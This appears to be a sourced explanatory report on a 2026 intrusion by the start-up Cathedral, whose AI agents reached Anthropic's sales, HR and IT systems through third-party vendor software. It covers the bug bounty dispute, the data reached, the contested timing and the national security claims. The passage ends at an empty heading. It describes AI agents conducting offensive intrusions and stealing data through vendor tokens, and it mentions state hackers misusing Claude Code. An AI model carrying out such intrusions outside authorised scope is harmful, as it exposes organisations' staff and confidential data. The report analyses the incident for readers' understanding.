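# Cathedral's 2026 intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

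## Cathedral, Anthropic and the bug bounty

In October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, told the AI developer Anthropic that its researchers had got into Anthropic's internal business systems. They had used AI agents, which are language models that take a series of actions with software tools to achieve a goal. They got in through third-party business software, meaning tools for sales, hiring, meetings or administration that a company rents from an outside vendor and connects to its own data. Cathedral said its agents needed less than 12 hours, which Anthropic disputes. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, but accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outside researchers who find and report security flaws. The Washington Post made the intrusion public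 on 26 October. A week later OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced that it would work with Cathedral.

The Post worked from a draft report, Cathedral's own unpublished account of the intrusion. The details below come from other outlets' retellings of the Post's article. The fullest are Yildirim (2026), *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, and a Chinese summary from 凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Both credit the Post for the contents of the draft report, so agreement between them suggests that they read the Post correctly but is not independent evidence of the intrusion.

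### Timeline

- 22 July 2026: Jeans, in *Exclusive-DOGE alumni launch military cyber startup with $1.4 billion valuation*, a Reuters story, reports Cathedral's name and mission for the first time.
- Days not public: Cathedral's researchers try for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and fail, according to Anthropic. They turn to third-party business software, and their agents find a way in.
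- Day not public: Anthropic's monitoring flags some of this activity before Cathedral reports it, and Anthropic shuts off the access "the same day", in the words of a spokesperson whom Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes from the Post.
- October 2026, day not public: Cathedral reports its findings to Anthropic through the bug bounty. It also notifies the vendors, whose names it withholds for security reasons.
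- 26 October: the Post publishes its article, which includes Anthropic's first public reply.
- Between 26 October and 3 November: Logan Graham, Anthropic's cybersecurity lead, disputes Cathedral's version in a post on X, which Wright (2026), in *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security*, reports.
- 2 November: OpenAI announces its work with the start-up, which it calls both "Cathedral" and "Cathedral Systems".
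- 19 November: Anthropic lists its shares on the Nasdaq exchange, at a valuation of about $2 trillion according to Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*.

Without start and end dates for the intrusion, nobody outside the two companies can check either side's figure for how long it lasted. The spokesperson's "same day" is also ambiguous. It could mean the day the monitoring raised a flag or the day Cathedral's report arrived, and the first would reflect much better on Anthropic's defences.

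### Cathedral's founders, money and purpose

Gavin Kliger, Luke Farritor, Marko Elez and Jack Stein founded Cathedral after working for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's short-lived body for cutting federal spending. DOGE spent much of 2025 firing staff and cutting costs, and more than 250,000 people left the federal workforce during that time.

Kliger, the chief executive, had been a senior software engineer at the data company Databricks. Farritor had been an intern at Musk's rocket company SpaceX and was on the team that won the $700,000 Vesuvius Challenge by using AI to read a papyrus scroll charred in a volcanic eruption. At DOGE he oversaw cuts at the General Services Administration. Elez had worked at SpaceX, X and xAI, all Musk companies. DOGE placed him at the Treasury Department, where, according to Jeans, his access to highly sensitive material worried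 a judge. He quit after the Wall Street Journal reported racist posts from an account it tied to him, and DOGE rehired him after President Trump and Vice President Vance spoke up for him. Almost no information is available about Stein, and Wright could not match any LinkedIn profile to him.

Three people with knowledge of the deal told Reuters that Cathedral had raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion. The venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital led the round and took board seats. Marc Andreessen and Shaun Maguire, both Trump allies, now hold those seats. Cathedral's spokesperson declined to comment to Reuters at the time, but 凤凰网 gives the same figures, citing PitchBook, a database of private investments.

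*Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* (Constantin, 2026) describes Cathedral as a "stealth" start-up in military cybersecurity. Two of the Reuters sources said it planned to win government contracts for AI-driven cyber operations, both offensive and defensive, against adversaries such as China. It was also looking to buy a data centre, or find a partner with one, to reserve computing power for those operations. The company has published almost nothing. Its website shows only its name in white on black, and its X profile has no posts, only a line about securing critical American infrastructure.

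By late October, three federal agencies had signed cybersecurity contracts with Cathedral, according to a senior administration official who spoke to the Post anonymously. The official said the administration was also working with the company to play out AI-related conflict scenarios. Jeans had pointed out in July that such closeness had risks as well as benefits, since a new administration or a Democratic Congress could scrutinize those contracts.

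### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

One of the founders had previously dealt with Anthropic on the government's side. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that talks on a long-term licence failed on 27 February 2026. Trump then ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using its products in military work. A judge has since called the blacklisting illegal, according to earlier Gizmodo coverage that Yildirim links to.

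Kliger was the Pentagon's chief data officer during at least part of this. Alper reported his new role for Reuters in March, a week after the break. The Pentagon said he would run its AI projects day to day and work directly with the leading AI developers. Kliger dates the job from December to April on his LinkedIn page, which Wright consulted, so he may have held the post for some months before the Pentagon announced it. The appointment drew criticism because he had reposted content from the white supremacist Nick Fuentes on social media. Kliger called the suggestion that he supports extremists "categorically untrue", PYMNTS reports.

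Kliger's part in the dispute is less clear. Several people familiar with the matter told Reuters that he was involved in the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic, but Reuters did not report what he did. His involvement establishes a conflict of interest, since a former official who had taken the government's side against Anthropic was, within months, running a company that broke into Anthropic's systems, but it does not establish a grudge. People with knowledge of the project told the Post that it was meant to draw attention to the security problems of leading American AI developers. That motive fits Kliger's work at the Pentagon, where he took part in official exercises on what would follow if a foreign power obtained those developers' research, though it does not rule out a grudge as well.

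### How a bug bounty works

Breaking into another party's computers is usually a crime, but a company can permit it within limits by running a bug bounty. The company publishes a scope, which lists the systems researchers may test and the methods they may use. Many companies add a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who keep to the rules. A researcher then chooses a target within the scope, looks for a flaw and collects just enough evidence to prove it exists. Good practice is to touch as little real data as possible.

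The finder then reports the flaw privately to the company. Its engineers try to reproduce the flaw, judge what an attacker could have done with it and fix it, and the company pays a reward that rises with the severity. OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, according to Wright. Publication normally comes last. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic follows this order when its models find flaws in other people's open-source software, telling the maintainers privately and giving them time to issue a fix before details come out.

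A company can give this permission only for what it controls. Anthropic can authorize strangers to attack its own servers but not a vendor's, even when the vendor's servers hold Anthropic's data. Much of the later dispute over the rules stems from this limit.

Anthropic runs its own bounty on HackerOne, a platform where companies post bounties and researchers submit reports. Under Anthropic's rules, a report earns nothing unless it includes enough detail to reproduce the flaw. Researchers must also open any test accounts with a HackerOne email address, so that Anthropic can investigate and confirm what they report. Identifiers like these also help a security team tell a researcher from an attacker when it notices unusual activity in its logs.

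The evidence points firmly to Anthropic's standing bug bounty programme, although accounts of the episode use both "program" and "challenge", and the latter suggests a time-limited contest. Yildirim describes a testing program in which Anthropic rewards researchers who find vulnerabilities, and 凤凰网 reports that Cathedral ran its agents under the bug bounty. By October, researchers had almost no other way to report flaws, because Anthropic (2026) had closed an older channel in May 2026 and told them to send everything to the bounty.

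Anthropic has also run a timed bounty, but for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited people skilled at jailbreaks to take part, and that round closed on 18 May 2025. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* admits researchers by application, requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement and directs reports of ordinary security flaws elsewhere. Neither program fits a break-in through sales and hiring tools. The 12 hours in the headlines are therefore Cathedral's claim about its own speed, not a limit set by a contest.

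### How vendor software connects to a company's data

Most companies rent their software for recruiting, payroll and sales, and it runs on the vendor's computers. The software needs the customer's data to be useful, so the customer connects it to that data.

A tool that transcribes meetings, for example, needs access to employees' calendars and calls. It stores the transcripts and may post summaries to a chat system such as Slack. An administrator at the customer approves this access once. From then on, the vendor holds a digital key, or token, that gives it access to the calendar and chat system without anyone typing a password. A large company may have hundreds of such connections, many of them set up by individual departments that wanted a convenient tool.

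A flaw at the vendor can expose the customer in two ways. The vendor keeps copies of the customer's data, and an intruder who gets past the vendor's checks can read them without having to get past the customer's own defences. The vendor also keeps the tokens, and an intruder who steals one can enter the customer's other systems, where the traffic may look like the vendor's normal work. Even a simple flaw can be enough, such as a web page that fails to check which customer is asking for a file. Several weaknesses in a row can form an access path, a chain that leads from outside a company to data inside it.

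The customer cannot repair the vendor's code, but it can limit what each tool may read, watch for unusual traffic and, as a last resort, switch the tool off. Anthropic switched off the affected software until the vendors had confirmed their fixes. The risk was already known inside the company. An Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September had listed its reliance on conventional commercial software among his complaints, 凤凰网 reports.

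Software that connects AI models to other systems has similar problems. In November, the firm Alt Security told Matthews it had found dozens of flaws in products built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. These findings are separate from Cathedral's intrusion, despite the similar headlines, and Alt Security reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems.

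### What each company stood to gain

Cathedral sells AI-driven cyber operations, so a fast break-in at one of the world's best-known AI developers also demonstrates its product. The reward can hardly have been the motive for a firm with $160 million in the bank. Cathedral wrote its draft report for a wider audience than Anthropic's security team, saying the findings should be "a wake-up call for every company in America", all of which are potential customers. The report also stresses national security, which suits the federal agencies Cathedral most wants as clients. Cathedral benefits if the intrusion appears fast and serious, and Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated both its speed and its seriousness.

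Anthropic was less than four weeks from its stock-market debut when the story broke. Business customers trusted it with confidential material, and a government had already labelled it a risk. Anthropic says that its own software withstood days of attack, the weakness lay in other firms' products, its monitoring worked, and the researchers broke the rules. A company in its position would want all of this to be true, and any of it may be correct. A company about to sell shares also has strong legal reasons not to make public statements that are inconsistent with its own logs.

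The anonymous official who told the Post that the draft report had raised national security concerns is not neutral either, because he or she works for an administration that was in open conflict with Anthropic and was paying Cathedral for its services.

All the parties have obvious interests at stake, so their most reliable statements are the ones that go against those interests. Anthropic had every reason to deny the intrusion but confirmed it, so it is about as certain as anything in the story that Cathedral's researchers got in. Cathedral has made no comparable public admission, and its spokesperson declined to answer the Post's questions.

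## What Cathedral reached and how serious it was

Cathedral says in its draft report that its agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and messages on Slack, Anthropic's staff chat system. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic described the intrusion differently. According to Yildirim, the company confirmed that the researchers had accessed a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said they did not reach users' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's source code or its model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

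The two lists are hard to match because Cathedral named kinds of documents, while Anthropic mostly named kinds of systems. In the table below, "no reported comment" means that the outlets retelling the Post's article do not give Anthropic's position, though Anthropic may have given it to the Post.

| Item | Cathedral | Anthropic | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to internal systems through third-party business software | Yes | Yes, to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems | Both affirm |
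| Salary and job-offer details | Reached | Confirms entry to human resources systems but does not name these records | Only Cathedral asserts |
| Meeting transcripts | Reached | No reported comment | Only Cathedral asserts |
| Slack messages about advanced models | Reached | No reported comment | Only Cathedral asserts |
| Business contacts and basic user account records | No reported comment | Reached | Only Anthropic asserts |
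| Claude conversations, source code and model weights | No reported claim to have reached them | Not reached | Only Anthropic asserts |
| Detection of some activity before Cathedral's report, and a cut-off the same day | No reported comment | Yes | Only Anthropic asserts |
| Use of the same flaws by other intruders | No reported comment | No evidence of any | Only Anthropic asserts |
| Cathedral's restraint and openness | It kept data access to the absolute minimum | It did not disclose everything it did | Disputed |
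| Importance for national security | High | Overstated by Cathedral | Disputed |

### Reading the two lists together

Neither company is reported to have denied anything on the other's list of what the researchers reached. Salaries and job offers are normally kept in human resources systems, which Anthropic says the researchers entered, so that part of Cathedral's list is very likely true. It is less clear which systems held the transcripts and Slack messages. They may have been in what Anthropic calls "IT", or they could have been in a sales tool, since sales teams often record customer calls and link their software to the company chat. If they were in a sales tool, many of the transcripts would be of sales calls, which would matter much less than a recording of Anthropic researchers planning the next model.

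Anthropic also admitted that Cathedral had reached contact details and user account records, a claim that no outlet attributes to Cathedral's draft report. The admission is probably true, because it could lose the company some goodwill among its customers. It also means that the list in the press is incomplete. It is unclear whose accounts the "user account records" describe. They may belong to Claude's users, whose names and email addresses would help a fraudster write convincing messages, or to people who log in to one of the business tools. The retellings don't include the number of people or records.

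"IT" is the vaguest word in Anthropic's statement, since it can refer to a queue of help-desk requests, a list of laptops, or the service that controls which employees may log in to what. An intruder in the log-in service may be able to open almost everything else, whereas help-desk requests would reveal only routine problems such as broken printers. "Limited" describes how many systems the researchers entered but doesn't indicate how important those systems were.

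The best evidence for Anthropic's denials comes from Cathedral. Its draft report stresses how serious the findings are, yet it describes salaries and chat messages, when a copy of the weights or the source code would have been the most alarming thing it could announce. Cathedral could have left a worse finding out of a report meant for a wide audience, but then Anthropic, weeks before its stock-market debut, would have issued a flat denial that Cathedral could expose as false at any time. So the denial about the weights is probably true.

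The denial about code may be narrower than it first looks. Yildirim and Chowdhary both write that "source code" was untouched, while 凤凰网 writes of the code of Anthropic's AI systems. If the Chinese wording is closer to what Anthropic told the Post, the denial does not cover the many smaller programs that a company writes for internal use. Engineers also often paste fragments of code into chat messages, so a company could honestly say that nobody had entered its code storage even if the messages Cathedral reached contained a few fragments.

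Cathedral says it followed good practice, which is to open only a record or two to prove that the rest are exposed. If it did, the amount of data it read is a poor guide to how much a thief could have taken. Anthropic's reported denials concern what the researchers did and do not rule out that an intruder with more time or fewer scruples could have gone further.

Cathedral wants readers to credit its restraint and to believe the worst about where its access paths could have led, but the more restraint it showed, the less it could have learned about where they led. Anthropic says the researchers reached little but did more than they disclosed. Both claims can be true if Anthropic's logs record everything the researchers did. If the logs have gaps, undisclosed activity is a reason to think the damage was greater than either company has listed.

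### Anthropic's response

In the statement Tangermann quotes, Anthropic's spokesperson claimed only that the company's monitoring had "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, without specifying how much or which activity.

It could mean most of the activity or very little. It could also refer mainly to the failed attempts on Anthropic's own software, since a company's monitoring should catch repeated attacks on its own servers. Activity inside a vendor's product is harder to see, because the vendor keeps many of the relevant logs. The spokesperson's sentence would still be true if Anthropic's monitoring had caught the failed attacks and missed the successful one. But the next part of the sentence, about shutting off access the same day, makes more sense if the alert concerned the successful route, since the failed attacks gave Cathedral no access to shut off.

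Anthropic has not said publicly when the first alert came or who acted on it. An alert can prevent harm if someone acts on it before an intruder opens the first transcript. After that, it can only help with the clean-up. Large companies receive many false alarms, and a real one can go unread until someone from outside calls.

Anthropic's claim that Cathedral left out part of its activity gives some indirect evidence about Anthropic's logs. To make that claim, Anthropic must have compared Cathedral's report with its own records and found activity the report did not mention, so it could reconstruct at least part of the intrusion independently. This does not show that the monitoring worked well at the time, since engineers can search old logs after a tip and find activity that triggered no alarm.

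Anthropic then cut off Cathedral's access and closed the exposed paths. It also switched off the affected software until the vendors had confirmed their fixes, which kept out anyone else who might have found the same flaws. This presumably inconvenienced the sales and recruiting staff who used those tools. Anthropic has not said whether it tested the fixes itself. If it didn't, its response was weaker because it relied on the vendors' word that the flaws were gone.

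The protection also covered only Anthropic. According to 凤凰网, several companies use the software for administration and sales. Those other customers may have been just as exposed until the vendors fixed their products. They cannot tell from the public accounts whether they were, because neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has named the vendors. Cathedral says it notified the vendors, so any warning to other customers would have had to come from them.

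Anthropic also says it has no evidence that anyone besides Cathedral exploited the flaws. This is more reassuring if Anthropic searched thoroughly and its logs go back far enough. The flaws may have existed for months before Cathedral's agents found them, and an earlier intruder who read files only on a vendor's servers would have left traces there but perhaps none at Anthropic. The statement would be stronger if the vendors had also searched their own logs, but Anthropic is not reported to have said whether they did.

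Anthropic also told federal officials about the intrusion, though the retellings do not name the agency or give a date. This suggests Anthropic considered the intrusion worth the government's attention, but it may also have wanted officials to hear its side, because Cathedral's draft report was circulating inside the administration. Anthropic gave this whole account to a newspaper. A mistake or exaggeration is less risky there than in a securities filing, where false statements can bring legal liability.

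### Stamos's assessment

The Post asked Alex Stamos, an outside specialist, to review the report. Stamos is chief information security officer at Cognition, a start-up that makes AI coding tools, and used to direct the Stanford Internet Observatory. He judged that the researchers had found a significant problem, according to 凤凰网. He thought the findings exposed lapses in how Anthropic managed its outside software vendors, and said the problem was hard but Anthropic could have done better. In Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026), he calls the risk from connecting third-party applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone.

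Stamos took the findings more seriously than Anthropic did. He also treated them as an example of a common weakness, which makes Anthropic look careless but not unusual. His reported remarks don't support the idea that Cathedral came close to Anthropic's models.

His opinion deserves weight because he has the expertise and no part in the dispute. He reviewed Cathedral's account of its own work, which let him judge whether the flaws were plausible and what they would expose. To check Anthropic's claims about its monitoring, he would have needed to see Anthropic's logs, and no outlet reports that he saw any.

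Cognition also has business interests here. It uses Anthropic's models, so Stamos has reason both to stay on good terms with the company and to want it to be strict about security. But Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, competes with Cognition's products. These interests conflict, and it is hard to see a clear slant in what he said.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Patch Tuesday will lead to Ransom Wednesday’*, reported Stamos's move to Cognition on 30 September, less than a month before the Post's story. Stamos argued then that attackers can run AI at almost no cost while defenders pay retail prices for the best models. Despite this concern about AI-driven attacks, in the remarks that the retellings carry, he blamed the intrusion on the way companies connect and supervise their software, a problem much older than AI agents. If he is right, the exposure at Anthropic was serious whether or not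 an AI agent found it.

Tangermann writes that "experts" saw a glaring gap in how AI developers manage their software providers. Stamos is the only one the retellings name, so the plural is not evidence of a consensus.

### What the messages and records could give a rival

"Slack messages about advanced models" could include many kinds of message, from a sales representative asking a colleague which version of Claude would suit a bank to a researcher explaining why a training run failed. A competitor would gain almost nothing from the first but might gain a great deal from the second.

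The systems Anthropic confirmed are commercial and administrative, which makes the first kind of message more likely. But a business tool connected to Slack can access whatever the administrator allowed, and broad permissions can cover many channels, including those where researchers talk. Neither company has published a message or named a channel.

If some of the messages did come from researchers, a rival could learn which models Anthropic planned to release and when, how they scored on internal tests, and what problems had turned up. The most valuable part would probably be the experience that staff share in passing. Training a large model involves many expensive experiments, and most ideas fail, so a competitor who learns which methods work and which don't can skip some of those experiments. A release date is worthless after the release, but knowledge of a good training method can stay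 useful for years.

Chat messages can also help an intruder get into other systems. Employees sometimes post passwords or links to confidential documents, and their conversations reveal who is responsible for which system.

A rival could not get the model itself from messages. Running the model requires its weights, which for a large model take up far more space than a chat history. Reading the messages would save a rival time and money by giving it better information about how to train a model, but it would still have to gather its own data, obtain enough chips and train one from scratch.

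The meeting transcripts may be as valuable as the messages. Earlier in October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. Yildirim reports that the FBI is exploring whether he wanted to pass information to the Saudi government. If the accusation is true, he thought such conversations were worth risking prison for. Transcription software makes a written record of the same kind of conversation, which an intruder can read from another continent.

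Salary and job-offer details show whom a company values most and whom it is trying to hire. A competitor could use them to lure researchers away with slightly better offers. A foreign intelligence service could use them to choose whom to approach, perhaps someone who earns less than colleagues in the same role. Neither would need technical knowledge of the models to do this, and one well-placed researcher could tell them more than months of chat messages.

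### Jacob Coxon's earlier complaint

The employee who had publicly complained about Anthropic's reliance on commercial software was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher. Pretraining is the first and largest stage in training a language model. Coxon resigned on 8 September and explained why in seven posts on X, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and that neither company was acting responsibly. About 100 million people had seen the posts by 10 September, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

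His criticism was mostly about the race to build AI that can improve itself, and less about software. 凤凰网 reports that he also called the company's course a reckless gamble and thought nobody should launch such technology from a private company's Slack.

In his remark about Slack, Coxon may have meant that it is not secure enough for such work, as his complaint about commercial software suggests. He may equally have meant that a few employees in a private chat should not be making decisions that affect everyone, and mentioned Slack only as an example of how informal the process was. His words "private company" fit this reading better. Cathedral's findings support the worry about security, but the worry about who decides would remain even if Anthropic's software were perfectly safe.

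Coxon worked on training models, and his remark suggests that staff discussed that work on Slack. This makes it somewhat more plausible that the messages Cathedral reached included technical ones. However, he was not a security specialist, and his reported comments do not point to any particular flaw or vendor.

Coxon had little to gain from the criticism. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave. In the interview he said, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." That pressure could explain why Anthropic, which knew the value of its secrets, still ran so much of its daily work on rented software. Building a safer replacement would have given its competitors time to get ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, paddo reports. Amodei was responding to the posts as a whole,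 so his reply can't be taken as an admission about Slack.

### The national security argument

A senior Trump administration official, who spoke to the Post anonymously, expressed the strongest alarm. According to 凤凰网, the official was shocked at how quickly outsiders had got into sensitive systems at a company the official saw as controlling something close to nuclear weapons material. If "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do it, the official said, the Chinese might not be far behind. Yildirim writes that officials fear Chinese hackers who obtained Anthropic's trade secrets could match its models and perhaps overtake them.

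In its draft report, Cathedral similarly described a severe mismatch between what attackers can now do and the defences around the country's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the supposed implications for national security.

The official's argument depends partly on comparing Cathedral with the Chinese state, and the comparison largely holds up. Calling Cathedral "kids" understates the abilities of a company with $160 million and a co-founder who had been the Pentagon's chief data officer. But a state intelligence service has more people and money, can keep trying for years, and does not have to follow the rules of a bug bounty. It can also use AI agents. Chowdhary notes that Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organizations. If Cathedral could get into these systems, a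 capable foreign service very likely could have too.

The evidence that access to these business systems put Anthropic's models at risk is thin. The comparison with nuclear material makes sense for the weights of a very capable model, which a thief could use directly, but not for a list of sales contacts. To reach the weights, an intruder would need a path from the rented business tools to the systems where Anthropic trains and stores its models. Companies that take security seriously keep such systems apart from their business tools, with separate log-ins and close control over what data may leave.

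Cathedral has not publicly claimed that such a path existed. If it kept its access to a minimum, as it says, it may never have looked for one. Anthropic has said that the researchers did not reach the weights, but in its reported statements it has not explained what would have stopped them. Describing how Anthropic separates its business systems from its research systems would address the official's worry far better than the complaint that Cathedral exaggerated.

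Anthropic's objection is therefore convincing about the models but weaker about ordinary espionage. Intelligence services collect meeting transcripts, salaries and internal messages to understand an organization and find people inside it to recruit, and this material can be valuable to them even if they never get access to the weights. On the present evidence, the intrusion was a serious exposure of business and personnel data. It may also have exposed research knowledge, and how much depends mostly on which Slack channels the agents could read.

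## Under 12 hours or several days

Cathedral says in its draft report that its agents took less than 12 hours to find access paths to sensitive information at Anthropic. Anthropic's statement to the Post doesn't contradict this, since it said only that the researchers first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software and then turned to vendors' tools. According to Wright, Logan Graham replied on X that the hack "actually" took "several days", which looks like a direct contradiction of Cathedral's claim.

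Only the words "several days" are a quotation from Graham. Wright supplied "the hack" and "actually", so Graham may have meant the whole effort, which would agree with the company's statement, or only the break-in through vendors' software, which would be hard to reconcile with Cathedral's claim. The first reading is more likely. Yildirim, retelling the company's statement, also writes of "several days" and applies the phrase to the failed direct attempts. The identification number X gave Graham's post encodes the time of posting, 6:38 p.m. New York time on 26 October, less than eight hours after Yildirim's article. Anthropic is unlikely to have given the Post one account of those days while Graham published a different one that evening.

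Wright calls Graham Anthropic's cybersecurity lead but does not describe the job. If Graham runs the defence of the company's own network, he has probably seen the logs himself. If he mainly studies what AI models can do in cyberattacks, he may be relying on what colleagues told him.

### When the clock starts and stops

The length of the intrusion depends on which events mark its start and end. The earliest sensible start is when the researchers first tested one of Anthropic's systems for weaknesses. Another possible start is when they gave up on Anthropic's own systems and began to examine the software it rents from vendors. The latest is when someone launched the agents that found a way in.

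The period could also be measured to different end points. It could end when the agents find an access path, or when they first read data by opening a transcript, a message or a record. Cathedral sends its report later, after someone has checked the findings and written them up. Finding a path and first reading data may be only minutes apart, since the obvious way to confirm that a path works is to open something it leads to. However, Cathedral claims "paths", and the retellings don't make clear whether the agents found one or all of them in under 12 hours.

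An example with invented times shows how much this matters. Suppose the researchers first probe Anthropic at 9 a.m. on a Monday and find no way in. At 2 p.m. on Thursday they turn to vendors' software, and they spend the rest of the day choosing targets and preparing the agents. They launch the agents at 8 a.m. on Friday. The agents find a path at 6 p.m. and read their first record at 7 p.m. Cathedral sends its report at 9 a.m. the following Monday.

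| Start (invented times) | Hours until path found | Hours until first data read | Hours until report sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First probe of Anthropic | 105 | 106 | 168 |
| Turn to vendors' software | 28 | 29 | 91 |
| Launch of the successful agent run | 10 | 11 | 73 |

Here Cathedral can truthfully say that its agents found a path in under 12 hours, and Graham that the hack took several days, since the agents needed 10 hours and the hack took 105. The time counted from the turn to vendors' software fits neither description, and it depends heavily on how long people took to prepare. If they had taken one hour instead of 18, it would have been 11 hours, and Cathedral could have said that the entire vendor route took under 12.

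The longest measure is the right one for judging how much time this team needed and how long Anthropic had to notice the attempted intrusion. The shortest is a better guide to how much time the next attacker might need, because anyone who has read about this episode can skip Anthropic's own software and start with its vendors. They would still have to find new flaws, since Anthropic says it has closed these paths.

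### What would make either claim false or misleading

Cathedral's claim would be false if the agents that found the paths had been running for more than 12 hours. That could have happened if the agents had switched from Anthropic's software to its vendors' on their own during one long run, because the run would then include the days of failed attempts. According to Anthropic, the researchers made the switch, which makes this somewhat less likely.

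The claim could also be true but selective. If Cathedral had launched five runs at vendors' software and four had found nothing, readers could infer little from the fifth run's time about how long such a break-in usually takes. The researchers could also have learned which outside tools Anthropic used, and how they were connected, during the failed days they spent probing the company's own systems. In that case, part of the work behind the successful run happened before the 12 hours began.

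Of the retellings, only Anthropic's account mentions the failed attempts. Cathedral may have mentioned them in its draft report, and if it said clearly that the under-12-hour figure covered only the successful run, it misled nobody. If it left them out, officials who read the draft got an incomplete picture of how long the break-in took, and its speed was what most alarmed the administration official who spoke to the Post.

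Graham's claim would be false if Cathedral had gone from its first probe to its first data read within a day or two. This seems unlikely, because the company made the same claim to the Post and could check its own logs, and Cathedral is not reported to have denied the failed attempts.

His claim would still mislead anyone who took it to mean that the route through vendors' software took days to break through. Failing to get through one company's defences is no evidence that another company's product was hard to break. "Several days" may also include nights, or a weekend, when nobody was trying. Counting calendar days makes an attack look slower than counting hours worked, and Anthropic had an obvious reason to prefer calendar days.

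Both figures are probably roughly right and measured from different events. No outlet reports that Anthropic has denied the narrower claim that the agents needed less than 12 hours once they were working on vendors' software.

### Agents' hours and people's hours

The claimed 12 hours cover the agents' work but not the human preparation it required. People had to choose Anthropic as the target, write the agents' instructions, and build or adapt the software that lets a language model run commands, keep notes and try again after a failure. Cathedral had probably built much of this software already for its business, so it would be unfair to count all of that work as part of this one intrusion. But a newcomer without those tools would need longer than Cathedral did.

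Elapsed time can also hide how much work the agents did. If 50 agents had worked in parallel for 10 hours, they would have done 500 hours of work, but a headline would still give the time as 10 hours. The retellings omit the number of agents and the cost of running them.

It is unclear how much people steered the agents once they were running. Chowdhary calls them "autonomous" but does not describe what the researchers did while they ran. Cathedral's staff may have given the agents one instruction and come back to a finished result, or they may have read the output every few minutes, picked out the promising leads and told the agents what to try next. "Our agents took less than 12 hours" would be true either way, but in the second case much of the skill would be the staff's. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, so someone must have set limits, either by watching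 the agents or by writing rules in advance.

None of the retellings names the models behind the agents. OpenAI announced in November that Cathedral's team would use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences, but that later project doesn't show which models Cathedral used against Anthropic. If the agents ran on a model that anyone can rent, many other groups could attempt the same thing soon, but fewer could if Cathedral had trained a model specially for hacking.

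### How "found paths" became "hacked in 12 hours"

Yildirim writes in her article of 26 October that Cathedral's agents took less than 12 hours "to find paths to sensitive information", but the line under the headline says more loosely that they took that long "to hack into Anthropic". Chowdhary, writing the same day, also says the agents found access paths, though his headline says they "reached" Anthropic's systems. He adds that neither company's account is independently settled. 凤凰网 likewise writes of finding a path, though its headline says Cathedral broke through Anthropic's internal systems. All three drew on the Post, so the Post probably described a search for paths too.

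Some coverage soon repeated the claim without attribution. Mathrubhumi's *Cathedral Startup Hacks Anthropic in 12 Hours* (2026), an Indian news story in Malayalam, opens by stating as fact that Cathedral hacked Anthropic within just 12 hours. It also reports that Cathedral broke into Anthropic's own sites, although Anthropic said the attempts on its own software had failed.

Two headlines on 28 October changed "under 12 hours" to "12 hours". Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, kept the word "claims". Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, kept "under 12 hours" in the article's summary. On the same day, Tangermann expanded what the agents had done in less than 12 hours from finding paths to also using them to open the transcripts, salary details and Slack messages, though he included Anthropic's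 point about the days of failed attempts.

A day later, AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an automated news summary, wrongly reported that Anthropic had confirmed the agents found a way in within that time. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers got in, but no outlet quotes it as confirming how quickly. The same summary correctly states that the figure covers the search for a path and not the time spent reading data.

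Wright wrote in an article on 3 November that Cathedral had told the Post that "the hack was performed in under twelve hours". This changed both the claim and its source. The figure came from Cathedral's draft report, and the company's spokesperson had declined to answer the Post's questions.

Dropping "under" did little harm, and if anything it made Cathedral look slightly slower. Replacing "found paths" with "hacked" mattered more, because it changed when the 12 hours seem to start and end. Readers of the original wording will count from when the agents started until they found a path, while readers of the retelling will assume that the 12 hours covered the whole operation, from the first attempt until Cathedral glimpsed the data. Graham's "several days" contradicts the retelling but only adds to the original account. Much of the apparent conflict between the two companies therefore comes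 from the retelling, though Cathedral had little reason to correct it because it wanted to look fast.

### Records that would settle the question

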